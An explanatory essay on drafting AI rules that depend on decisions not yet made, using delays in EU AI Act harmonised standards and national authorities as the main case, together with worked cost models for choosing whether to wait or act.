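# Timing AI rules that depend on decisions not yet made elsewhere

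## How one AI rule comes to depend on another

Many AI rules cannot work fully until someone other than their author makes a further decision. For example, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes recruitment software as "high-risk". From 2 December 2027, a company that sells CV-screening software in the EU must, among other duties, make sure the product reaches "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act gives no figure for that level and no method for setting one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to the way EU product law works, in which legislators state the result they want and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission, the EU's executive, has requested such standards, including data quality, human oversight and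 cybersecurity. By October 2026 one standard, on quality management, was in place and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its author keeps up to date.

The accuracy duty is a *dependent rule*, meaning a law, code, treaty duty or company commitment that cannot fully work until another body decides something. The missing standard is the *awaited decision*, which in other cases could be a law, a ratification or a competitor's next move. The duty binds the CV company in December 2027 even if there is still no standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say EU drafting policy is to word requirements precisely enough that companies and authorities can judge compliance without one. The company may choose its own test of accuracy and defend it, but it has no assurance that an inspector will agree.

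A *harmonised standard* would supply that assurance. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The citation brings a *presumption of conformity*, the legal assumption that whoever follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. In practice, the burden of proof moves to the authorities, who must show that the product falls short. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption of the quality management standard to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, so following the standard brought no presumption of conformity for the first three months.

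When suitable harmonised standards are missing, the Commission may adopt technical rules called *common specifications*. For general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and much else, it has so far relied on a *code of practice*, a voluntary document showing how providers can meet their duties under the Act. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a standard, but following the code gives providers no presumption of conformity.

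### Who makes AI rules, and how fast

Legislatures usually move slowly but sometimes act quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that postponed the high-risk duties, took under eight months from proposal to signature. It was signed less than four weeks before the duties' original start date of 2 August 2026. Legislatures also separate the day a law enters into force from its *application date*, the day its duties begin to bind, and expect the standards and authorities to be in place by the second date.

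Regulators can often act within months because a legislature has already given them the powers they need. From December 2027, for example, some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. The Commission published a draft template for that assessment in November 2026, with comments open until mid-January (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

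Standards bodies take longer because they work by consensus. The standards for the AI Act are written by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations with a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society. Their first standard reached the Official Journal more than three years after the Commission asked for it. Outsiders also find it hard to follow the committee's work, which matters to anyone planning around its standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed this lack of transparency in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

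Treaty conferences are usually the slowest. Governments first have to agree on a text. Then a set number of them must usually ratify it, or formally accept it under their own law, before it binds anyone. A single large government can stall the process for years by not taking part.

AI companies can make rules the fastest. A company's *safety framework* is its policy on which dangerous AI capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The company can publish or rewrite this framework as soon as its management agrees.

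Problems arise when a body that can act quickly writes a rule that depends on the work of a slower body. A parliament can set the date a duty takes effect in one vote, but it can't force a committee of experts to agree on how to test a hiring tool.

### Content, authority, capacity, reciprocity

The CV company's problem with accuracy is a *content* dependency, meaning that the awaited decision will determine what counts as compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app telling everyone they are healthy could score about as well. Likewise, if one applicant in fifty suits the job, a hiring tool that rejects everybody is 98% accurate. Somebody therefore has to choose which errors to count, how to weigh them, whose data to measure them on and what score is good enough.

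Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the standard will make those choices. European standards committees tend to avoid contested questions of value, and the accuracy standard will probably tell companies how to select and document a measure but let them set the pass mark. The standard is unfinished, so this is only a forecast, but a legislature that delays its rule to wait for the standard could get a procedure for choosing a measure without the pass mark it had hoped for.

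An *authority* dependency exists where a higher level of government may override the rule. Suppose a US state requires AI developers to publish their safety tests, and developers hire staff and set up reporting to comply. If Congress then passes a national law that displaces the state's, which lawyers call *preemption*, that work may be wasted. The possibility alone can make companies hold off. The EU's AI Act contains a milder version. Under the amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws already protect people well enough that some of the Act's duties need not apply. Until then, manufacturers of products covered by those laws cannot be sure which of the duties they will have to meet.

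With a *capacity* dependency, the rule is clear enough, but the people who should apply it are not in place. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors who check certain products before sale. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 only 9 of the 27 states had named both. Another 12 had made partial progress, and 6 had named neither.

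The pressing problem for makers of AI medical devices is the lack of assessors approved under the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device assessors, expects that approvals cannot begin until perhaps early 2027, because EU and national implementing rules have to come first. That would leave less than two years to approve the assessors and then assess the devices before the duties begin in August 2028. Under certain conditions, the amending law lets assessors who already work under other product laws step in for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties start.

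*Reciprocity* is the dependency in which one party's restraint achieves little unless others show restraint too. If a laboratory delays a risky model and its rival releases a similar one the same month, the public is hardly safer and the first laboratory has lost customers. One response is the *competitor-contingent commitment*, a promise that binds a company only if its competitors are in a stated position or take stated steps. Governments face the same problem. EU officials warn that competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, and they want a global agreement, which Washington resists. The EU has also backed a plan led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. It has not made its own law conditional on either the agreement or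 the monitoring body.

One rule can depend on several of these at once, and they should be considered separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The CV company checks its own product, so the shortage of outside assessors does not affect it. But it does need the accuracy standard, and by the summer of 2026 many countries had not named the authority it will answer to. In the Omnibus, the legislators say that late standards and late national authorities both made compliance more burdensome than expected. Publishing all the standards would not have put the missing authorities in place.

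### Acting early or waiting

Whoever writes a dependent rule has to either act on incomplete information or hold back until the other body decides. Both cost something.

Acting early risks rework. In 2023 the international standards organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within a company. But the European Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. A firm that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 at once to prepare for the Act can presumably reuse some of its work, but not all of it. Acting early can also leave companies with two conflicting sets of instructions if the awaited decision goes the other way. Finally, it can cause lock-in, because firms build products, contracts and jobs around the first workable rule and then have reasons to defend it against a better one.

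The case for waiting rests on its *option value*, which is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. The EU's legislators made a similar argument when they postponed the high-risk duties. Standards, guidance and authorities were all late, and the legislators judged that keeping the 2026 date would raise costs by more than the benefits of keeping it.

Waiting, though, leaves people unprotected in the meantime. A duty that starts in December 2027 does not help someone rejected by a badly built screening tool early that year. Some of the protection will also still be missing after the delay ends, because the AI Act has a grace period. A type of system that is already lawfully on the market when the duties begin may stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Each month of postponement gives sellers another month to release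 products that qualify for this exemption.

Waiting for another body's decision may also reduce the pressure on that body to finish. A committee that knows a law will start in August has a reason to finish by August. If the legislature moves the date because the committee is late, that reason weakens, because the committee has seen that the date can move. It is hard to tell how much this matters in the EU's case. The Commission extended its first deadline for the standards, and the standards bodies missed the new one too. Reduced pressure could explain that, but so could equally well a job that was too hard to finish by either deadline.

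### When each body waits for the other

Sometimes the body that a rule depends on is itself waiting for a decision elsewhere, and the chain leads back to the original rule. The accuracy requirement comes close to this. Legislators left the detail to standards. If Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right, the standards committee will leave the pass mark to companies and, in the end, to enforcement agencies. Agencies and courts could settle it case by case, but only once the duties apply, and legislators postponed those duties partly because the standards were late. Each party has acted reasonably, but none has specified how accurate a hiring tool must be.

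The national authorities may form another circular dependency. Legislators moved the application date partly because authorities were missing, as the Omnibus records. The delay, by inference, gives a government with a crowded parliamentary calendar less reason to set up an authority for duties that do not yet bind. The dependency does not hold everywhere, since nine countries had named both authorities by June 2026.

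Between rivals the same pattern can arise with no legal link at all. Game theorists call it an *assurance game*: each party prefers to act if the others act, and to hold back if they do not. Suppose two governments each value the outcomes like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

- both adopt a strict rule: 3
- it holds back while the other adopts the rule: 2
- neither adopts it: 1
- it adopts the rule alone: 0

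If a government puts the chance that the other will act at *p*, acting is worth 3*p* to it on average, and holding back is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Acting is better only when *p* is above one half. Two governments that would both be happiest with the rule can therefore hold back indefinitely, each correctly expecting the other to do the same. A credible signal from either that it will act could lead both to act. But if holding back while the other acts is worth 4 instead of 2, because the holdout attracts the other's industry, then holding back is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* whatever the other is likely to do. In that case reassurance cannot make acting worthwhile, and the payoffs themselves have to change.

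### The order of the work

Someone drafting a dependent rule first has to find out which missing decision is delaying the rest, since the most visible delay is not always the one that matters. They then have to decide whether to wait or act, and the answer may differ for different parts of the same rule.

The drafter also has to decide when the duty starts. The drafter can set a fixed date or tie the start to a *trigger*, a stated event such as the publication of standards. A trigger may never occur, so careful drafters pair it with a *backstop date*, on which the duty starts if the trigger has not yet occurred. If the duty starts before the awaited decision is made, companies need interim rules to follow until then.

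The drafter can also press the body that is late by including a *default rule*, fixed in advance, which takes effect if that body misses its deadline. If the rule might be preempted, or undercut by a neighbouring government with laxer rules, the drafter has to write one that survives this. If the obstacle is reciprocity, meaning that each party will act only if others do, the drafter has to get several parties to move together. A company drafting its own safety framework has to decide how far its promises should depend on what its competitors do.

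## Finding the step that holds up the rest

A drafter can find the decision that is delaying a rule by listing every input the rule needs, along with who owns it, the date the owner has promised, how reliably the owner has met past dates, and what cannot start without it. These dependencies link the inputs into chains, and the drafter adds up the time along each one. The chain that finishes last, which project planners call the critical path, sets the earliest date on which the rule can fully work, so saving a month on a shorter chain does not bring that date forward.

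For the company that sells CV-screening software, the list at the end of 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Input | Owner | Promised date | Record so far | What waits for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards on accuracy, data, risk and other subjects | CEN and CENELEC | April 2025, then August 2025 | Missed both dates | Citation, and an accepted way to test the product |
| Citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | After its review of each standard | 94 days for the first standard | Presumption of conformity |
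| National authorities | Member states | 2 August 2025 | 9 of 27 states had named both by June 2026 | Inspections and penalties |
| Changes to the product and its paperwork | The company | 2 December 2027 | Unknown (six months assumed below) | Sale of new products after that date |

The first row is too coarse to plan with. It covers about ten documents at different stages, some of which rely on others.

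### From request to citation

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and set a new deadline of August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. A presentation that the standards committee gave to the Council of the EU lists the second deadline as August 2026. Even by that deadline, only one standard was on time.

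The standards bodies' own forecasts slipped too. In April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025). The committee also expected to release its drafts for public comment one after another in summer 2025. It released the first at the end of October and the next main draft in May 2026.

A European standard goes through five stages after the request:

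1. In drafting, a working group of experts writes the text. Members send comments, the editor answers them, and anyone unhappy with an answer can ask the group to reconsider it.
2. In the public enquiry, standards bodies from 34 countries collect comments and vote. The countries include some outside the EU, such as the UK and Türkiye. Anyone in a member country may comment, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for people following the work. A draft passes only if enough countries vote for it and those countries have enough of the population.
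3. In the formal vote, the national bodies decide on the revised text. Under an exceptional measure, the most delayed drafts can skip this vote if the enquiry goes well.
4. On publication, companies can buy the standard and use it, but it does not yet bring a presumption of conformity.
5. Before citation, the European Commission reviews the published standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

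### Why the drafts were late

The draft on quality management entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18286* (2025). That was 29 months after the Commission's request, and citation came 12 months after the enquiry began. So about 70% of the wait for the first standard came before the enquiry, while a working group prepared a text that most outsiders could not see.

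For part of that time, the experts were writing standards for an unfinished law. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when they built a vocabulary for AI risks in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. They had to follow the Act through seven published versions, four of them released after the Commission requested the standards. The final text came out in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline. Work on the risk management standard started only in April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

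The committee could not borrow much from existing standards either. In 2024 it declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, deals with risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act deals with risks to people outside that organisation. The paper also cites an analysis by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that no earlier standards under this branch of EU product law had to cover fundamental rights. The committee was used to writing safety requirements for machines, and it now had to specify how a company should check for discrimination.

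Some of the content is hard to put into a general standard. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of robustness, which the Act requires alongside accuracy. Roughly, a system is robust if its performance stays stable when its inputs change. But someone has to decide which measure of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. A filter that protects children from harmful videos should rarely let one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. For a hiring tool, the relevant change might be an unusual CV layout, or applicants from a country that was missing from the training data. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can cover all these differences, and propose adding standards for particular uses. These would help the CV company more than a general text, but would add documents to a programme that is already late.

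The work also involved more than 1,000 experts in five working groups, according to Nannini and colleagues, who report over 400 requests for reconsideration on the risk management draft alone. The workload was heavy enough that in March 2025 the committee issued a health and safety paper with tips for experts on managing stress, as ETUC reported.

Finally, the Commission began checking drafts before the enquiry as well as after publication. The working group finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry opened five months later, on 7 May 2026. The check may account for only part of that time, because the committee was also seeking approval for a revised scope. An early check could save time later if it prevents the Commission from rejecting a finished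 standard.

A stricter deadline would not have removed most of these causes. They suggest that the committee missed its dates mainly because the job was too large for the time allowed, and less because nobody was pressing it to finish.

### The first standard to finish

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one that has gone through every stage. (Draft standards' numbers start with "prEN" and finished ones with "EN".) It entered enquiry seven weeks after the planned date of 10 September 2025. The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft missed both thresholds, for the number of countries in favour and for their share of the population. ETUC reported that the countries and other participants had sent in 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each one, and the working group set aside five days in London in early March to discuss the disputed answers.

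The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the finished standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standards bodies adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert records. The failed enquiry was the most visible setback in the programme, but only 224 days passed between the start of the enquiry and the close of the vote.

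EN 18286 mainly covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. Under the enquiry draft, a provider needed procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the product, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It also had to list every legal requirement that applied to its system and choose a way to meet each one, such as following another harmonised standard.

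Most of those other standards do not exist yet. The CV company can now rely on a presumption of conformity for its management system, but not for the accuracy of its product. Nannini and colleagues call the standards "a dependency graph, not a checklist", because following one properly means drawing on the others.

### What 349 days would mean for the others

EN 18286 was adopted 255 days after its enquiry began, and the Commission cited it 94 days later, for a total of 349 days. At that pace, a standard has to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the duties for hiring tools begin. To give companies six months to adapt before the duties begin, it had to enter enquiry by 18 June 2026.

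Three of the main drafts met the June date, according to CEN's catalogue entries. They cover risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), cybersecurity (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) and logging, the automatic recording of what a system does (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft on human oversight came later, and the British standards body put it out for comment on 30 July (BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). For the rest, the latest information comes from ETUC's February newsletter and a July list from Luxembourg's government, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

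| Standard | Article of the Act | Last reported stage | Citation date at EN 18286's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Cited 14 October 2026 | – |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Entered enquiry 7 May 2026 | 21 April 2027 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Entered enquiry 15 May 2026 | 29 April 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Entered enquiry 28 May 2026 | 12 May 2027 |
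| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | 14 | Out for comment 30 July 2026 | 14 July 2027 |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | 13 | In development, July 2026 | No enquiry date to count from |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | About to go to the Commission for its first check, February 2026 | No enquiry date to count from |
| Data quality (prEN 18284) | 10 | In development, July 2026 | No enquiry date to count from |
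| Bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | In development, July 2026 | No enquiry date to count from |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | 43 | In development, July 2026 | No enquiry date to count from |

Four supporting standards were also unfinished in July 2026. One specifies logging in more detail, and the others describe how to test language systems, computer vision systems and systems that classify or recommend.

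The drafts on accuracy, data and bias matter most to a hiring tool and are among those without a reported enquiry date, so they are on the CV company's critical path. In February the working group hoped to send the data and bias drafts to the Commission by 15 June. If the Commission then took five months, as it did for risk management, the enquiries would open in mid-November, about a month before the cut-off. The accuracy draft is harder to track. It was numbered prEN 18229-2, but the committee has since split its drafts differently and given that number to transparency. Luxembourg's list of the main drafts has no separate entry for accuracy.

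All these dates are based on a single standard, so they illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. Other drafts could move faster, because a draft that passes its enquiry may skip the formal vote, which EN 18286 could not do. They could also move more slowly, particularly where one draft depends on another. The logging draft includes the risk management standard in its requirements, so a company cannot fully apply the logging standard until the risk management standard is out. Nannini and colleagues expect the data standard to rely on the bias standard in the same way. If so, finishing the data standard first would help companies little.

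CEN's catalogue, a rough cross-check, lists planned publication dates of 30 March 2027 for the risk management standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. If the Commission again took about 94 days, the citations would come in early July and at the start of September, ten to sixteen weeks later than in the table. The company would have only three months to adapt to the logging standard. But catalogue dates have been wrong in both directions. The risk management standard entered its enquiry almost 15 months after the planned date, while EN 18286 came out more than six months before its planned publication date of 31 January 2027.

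Warnings about missing standards that predate the postponement also need updating. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, when the duties for hiring tools were due to start that August and the standards bodies hoped to finish in the last quarter of the year. On that schedule, companies would have spent months under the duties without the standards. The postponement moved the start back by 16 months for hiring tools and by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Companies would now face a gap only where a standard isn't finished by the new start date.

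Even a standard that arrives on time may leave the hardest choice open. According to DIN's summary, the draft risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify the acceptable levels. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect something similar for accuracy. A drafter should therefore check what an awaited standard will settle before putting it on the critical path.

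### Authorities and assessors

Delays in naming national authorities form a separate chain. The CV company checks its own product, so it can finish its work in a country that has not named a market surveillance authority. A rejected applicant there is worse off, because nobody is responsible for inspecting the tool. It therefore helps to draw two maps, one ending when companies can comply and the other when someone can enforce the rule.

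For a company that makes AI medical devices, the step that holds up the rest may be the approval of assessors. The implementing rules must come first, then each country's notifying authority must approve assessors, and only then can the assessors examine devices. If approvals begin in early 2027, the earliest date Team-NB expects, about 19 months remain for approving assessors and examining devices. An assessor based in one of the six countries that had named neither authority by June 2026 would have nowhere to apply. Team-NB's estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, since its members would benefit from an easier approval process, but the order of the steps does not depend on that estimate.

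A simple way to test such a map is to suppose that one input arrives tomorrow and ask what work could then begin. If the accuracy standard arrived, the CV company and the device maker could both start testing against it at once, but the device maker would still have to wait for an assessor before selling a new product under the Act.

### When a second law needs its own standards

Some dependencies do not appear in the rule's own text. The AI Act's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers only threats specific to AI. It leaves conventional product security to the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements. ETSI, the third of the European standards organisations, accepted the Commission's request for standards under that law in April 2025. It is writing 17 standards for particular kinds of product, including operating systems, routers and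 browsers.

A product that falls under both laws may therefore need two sets of standards, from different committees with different timetables. Nannini and colleagues found a similar problem among three technical documents on AI security, one each from CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and the international bodies. The documents overlap, but nobody has published a guide to which parts of one satisfy the requirements of another. Each company has to work this out itself, with no official confirmation that it is right.

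The two programmes can also leave a gap between them. Suppose the CV company sells an AI agent that reads applications inside its own web browser. The AI Act would treat it as high-risk because it screens job applicants, and the Cyber Resilience Act would probably cover it as a browser. But Nannini and colleagues note that ETSI excluded browsers with built-in AI agents from its browser standard. The company could have prEN 18282 in time and still lack a matching standard under the Cyber Resilience Act. Its map needs another row, with ETSI as the owner, which a drafter working only from the AI Act would have left out.

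## Deciding whether to wait or act

A drafter who maps the missing inputs can estimate how long the awaited decision will take. A simple rule favors acting now if the harm prevented during the expected wait outweighs the expected work of redoing whatever the decision undoes.

Suppose a rule on hiring tools would prevent €10 million of harm a year, after subtracting what companies spend on complying. There is a 40% chance that the awaited decision will contradict the rule, and redoing the work would then cost €15 million. The expected cost of rework is therefore 0.4 × €15 million, or €6 million. At €10 million a year, the harm from waiting reaches €6 million after 0.6 of a year, so the break-even wait is 7.2 months.

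If a standards body promises its decision in four months, waiting allows 3.3 of harm and avoids 6 of expected rework, so waiting is better. If the decision takes 16 months instead, waiting allows 13.3 of harm to avoid the same 6 of rework.

The result is only as accurate as the inputs, and the chance of rework is usually a guess. If a drafter puts that chance between 20% and 40%, the break-even wait is between 3.6 and 7.2 months. A promised four-month wait falls inside that range.

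The rule also assumes that the awaited decision will settle the question. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if the missing knowledge never arrives. The EU's accuracy standard, for instance, may let companies set the pass mark. If such a standard removed only half of the expected rework, waiting for it would save 3 and the break-even wait would fall to 3.6 months, so a four-month wait would be slightly too long even if the standard arrived on time.

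The answer can also differ between parts of one rule. Suppose the rule on hiring tools has two duties that prevent equal harm, but one is much cheaper to redo:

| Duty | Harm prevented per year | Cost of rework | Expected rework (40% chance) | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.9 months |
| Pass a prescribed accuracy test | 5 | 12 | 4.8 | 11.5 months |
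| Both together | 10 | 15 | 6 | 7.2 months |

With a four-month wait, the drafter should start the reporting duty now and hold back only the test, because treating the rule as a single package would delay both.

### Four short waits

Suppose the standards body promises a decision in four months, then extends the deadline by four months three times and delivers in month 16. Each time, the drafter compares 3.3 of harm from waiting with 6 of expected rework from acting, and waits. The drafter is right to ignore the earlier harm, because nobody can undo it. But the four waits together cause 13.3 of harm and avoid the rework only once. The total harm exceeds the expected rework by the end of the second wait.

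The drafter forecast wrongly by taking each new date at face value, although the previous date had failed. Suppose instead that every promised date has the same chance, *q*, of slipping by another four months. The expected wait is then 4/(1 − *q*) months, which exceeds 7.2 months once *q* is above 44%. Above that level the drafter should act, even though the next promised date is only four months away. An estimate of 44% is not high for a body that has missed two deadlines in a row, as the EU's standards committee did.

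A missed date isn't always a sign that more will be missed, since the work may still have moved forward. If the committee has held its final vote and only needs another month to publish, waiting that month adds a loss of 0.8 but still avoids a loss of 6. The drafter should therefore ask for evidence that a stage has been completed before agreeing to wait again.

### The option value of waiting

The 6 in the example comes from an older idea in economics. The usual test for a project is whether its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, were among the economists who saw that this test can give the wrong answer when the project is irreversible and better information will come later.

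Suppose a developer wants to drain a wetland. Draining it now is worth 10, and draining it next year is worth 9. Keeping it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16, and scientists will know which within a year. Keeping it is worth 8 on average, so by the usual test the developer should drain it now. But a developer who waits can keep the wetland if it turns out to be worth 16 and drain it for 9 if not. Waiting is therefore worth 12.5 on average, compared with 10 for draining now.

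*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes two ways economists measure this advantage. Arrow and Fisher's measure, called quasi-option value, is what the information is worth to someone who is going to wait anyway. A developer who waited without getting the scientists' answer would drain the wetland next year, which is worth 9. The answer raises the value of waiting to 12.5, so the information is worth 3.5. Dixit and Pindyck's measure, from their work on business investment, compares the best plan overall with the best plan for someone who must choose now or never, which gives 12.5 − 10, or 2.5. The two measures differ by 1, which is the value lost by delaying.

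A drafter who mistakes the first measure for the second will wait too long. In the hiring example, the information is worth 6 to a drafter who waits, whether it arrives after four months or 16. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 2.7 for the four-month wait and zero for the 16-month wait, because acting at once is better than waiting 16 months. Information is nearly always worth something, so a positive option value on the first measure is not enough reason to wait. The drafter also has to subtract what is lost by waiting.

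Waiting is also often less safe than in the wetland example, where it preserves the wetland. When a legislature postpones a rule, the activity that causes the harm continues.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) covers reasons both to wait and to act early. One reason to wait is that a power station cannot recover the money it spent on equipment to clean its smoke if the pollution proves harmless. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years and some of their damage is permanent, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

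In Pindyck's first model, the policy is permanent, all of its cost is sunk, and estimates of the damage drift unpredictably. The government should then wait until the damage per unit of pollution reaches the usual cost-benefit threshold multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty rises. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and annual volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the threshold doubles. At 10% volatility, it rises by about 40%. The threshold also depends on how long the pollution lasts. It is half as high for a pollutant that never breaks down as for one that decays at 4% a year, which would cancel the doubling.

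These results do not support a general presumption in favour of waiting. Pindyck describes earlier work by the economist Charles Kolstad that reached a similar conclusion. When a policy has no sunk costs, faster learning about permanent pollution is a reason to pollute less at first. When some of the policy's cost is sunk, uncertainty could be a reason to pollute either less or more at first.

The drafter of an AI rule needs to know which losses are permanent. A company can't recover the money it spent on a testing system that the final standard rejects. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, a later rule can't bring the copies back. The harm from a badly built hiring tool is partly reversible, because a court can compensate a rejected applicant but usually can't give them the job.

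### Speed limits on a technology

Besides making a rule now or later, the drafter can let the technology grow only as fast as people learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this choice with a mathematical model in *Technology Speed Limits*.

They distinguish two kinds of learning. In learning by doing, people discover a technology's effects by using it on a larger scale, but they risk spreading something harmful that they cannot withdraw. In learning by waiting, people keep the scale the same and learn more as time passes, which delays the benefits. Some side effects may appear only after both wide use and enough time.

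In the model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. A firm decides how fast to scale it up and can't scale it back. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator. The regulator can tax the firm, cap the technology or do both, but doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or how far its interests differ from society's.

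Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, given its own information, then sets that as the limit and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The firm may go slower and pays no tax for anything below the limit.

A small example shows what the limit can achieve. Suppose a hiring tool has a 60% chance of being good. For each group of employers that uses it, a good tool brings society a gain of 1 a year and a bad one a loss of 2. One year of use by a single group is enough to tell which it is. Over two years, the choices compare as follows:

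- ban it: 0
- release it to ten groups at once: −4
- start with one group and expand to ten only if the tool is good: 5

A firm that receives all the gains but bears only a tenth of the losses would still release it to ten groups at once, because doing so is worth 10.4 to the firm, while starting small is worth only 6.4. A cap of one group in the first year, rising to ten if the results are good, is worth 5 to society.

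The limit is optimal in the sense that it gives the best guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy they consider has a better worst case across all combinations of what the firm might know and want. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can beat the regulator's own preferred path, and the limit does at least as well as that path. If the firm chooses to go slower than the limit, it has some reason to hold back, and a reason strong enough for a risk-loving firm is strong enough for society too. But a policy with the best guarantee need not have the best average result, and a regulator with good forecasts might do better with a less cautious policy.

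The speed limit is also provably *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator could never later switch to a policy that is at least as good against every possible firm and better against some. If the technology has a finite number of levels, no other policy with the best guarantee has this property. Time consistency matters for dependent rules because legislatures can't easily bind themselves. A firm that expects the regulator to abandon a policy has a reason to hold out until that happens, and a speed limit doesn't give it one. However, the proof applies only if the regulator's aims stay the same, and an election or a successful lobbying campaign could change them.

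Other assumptions are harder to meet. The regulator has to be able to measure the technology's scale and stop the firm at the limit. The firm and society also have to agree on which outcomes are good and bad, and differ only in how much they care about each. That leaves out a seller who profits because a tool screens out people it shouldn't. The model also has only one firm, so it doesn't show what happens when a competitor abroad faces no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide it and how to enforce it.

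Their result extends to cases where time helps people reduce the harm as well as learn about it, such as through safety research or new institutions. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) derives a related condition without any learning. Adopting a technology at some slower speed is better than adopting it instantly if the disruption this avoids outweighs the gains lost.

### When the others are waiting too

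The break-even calculation assumes the awaited decision will come on its own, but the body responsible for it may be doing the same calculation. Suppose two governments both need a method for testing hiring tools, and either could write one for the other to copy. Unlike in an assurance game, only one of them has to act, and each would prefer that the other do it.

Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff studied a version in 1984 in which everyone values the job equally but nobody knows what it would cost the others. According to *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994), parties with higher costs wait longer in this model, so the one with the lowest cost does the job, but only after a delay.

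The length of the delay depends on the costs of acting and waiting, and on how many governments could act. Suppose two identical governments each lose 10 a year until one of them writes the test, which costs that government 6. Each is indifferent between acting and waiting when the other has about a 14% chance of acting in any given month, because the 0.83 lost by waiting a month then equals a 14% chance of saving 6. In that equilibrium, it takes 3.6 months on average before one of them acts. With 27 identical governments it takes 6.9 months, because each has more others to leave the job to. On average, no government gains by waiting, because it loses as much from the delay as it saves by sometimes letting another pay for the test.

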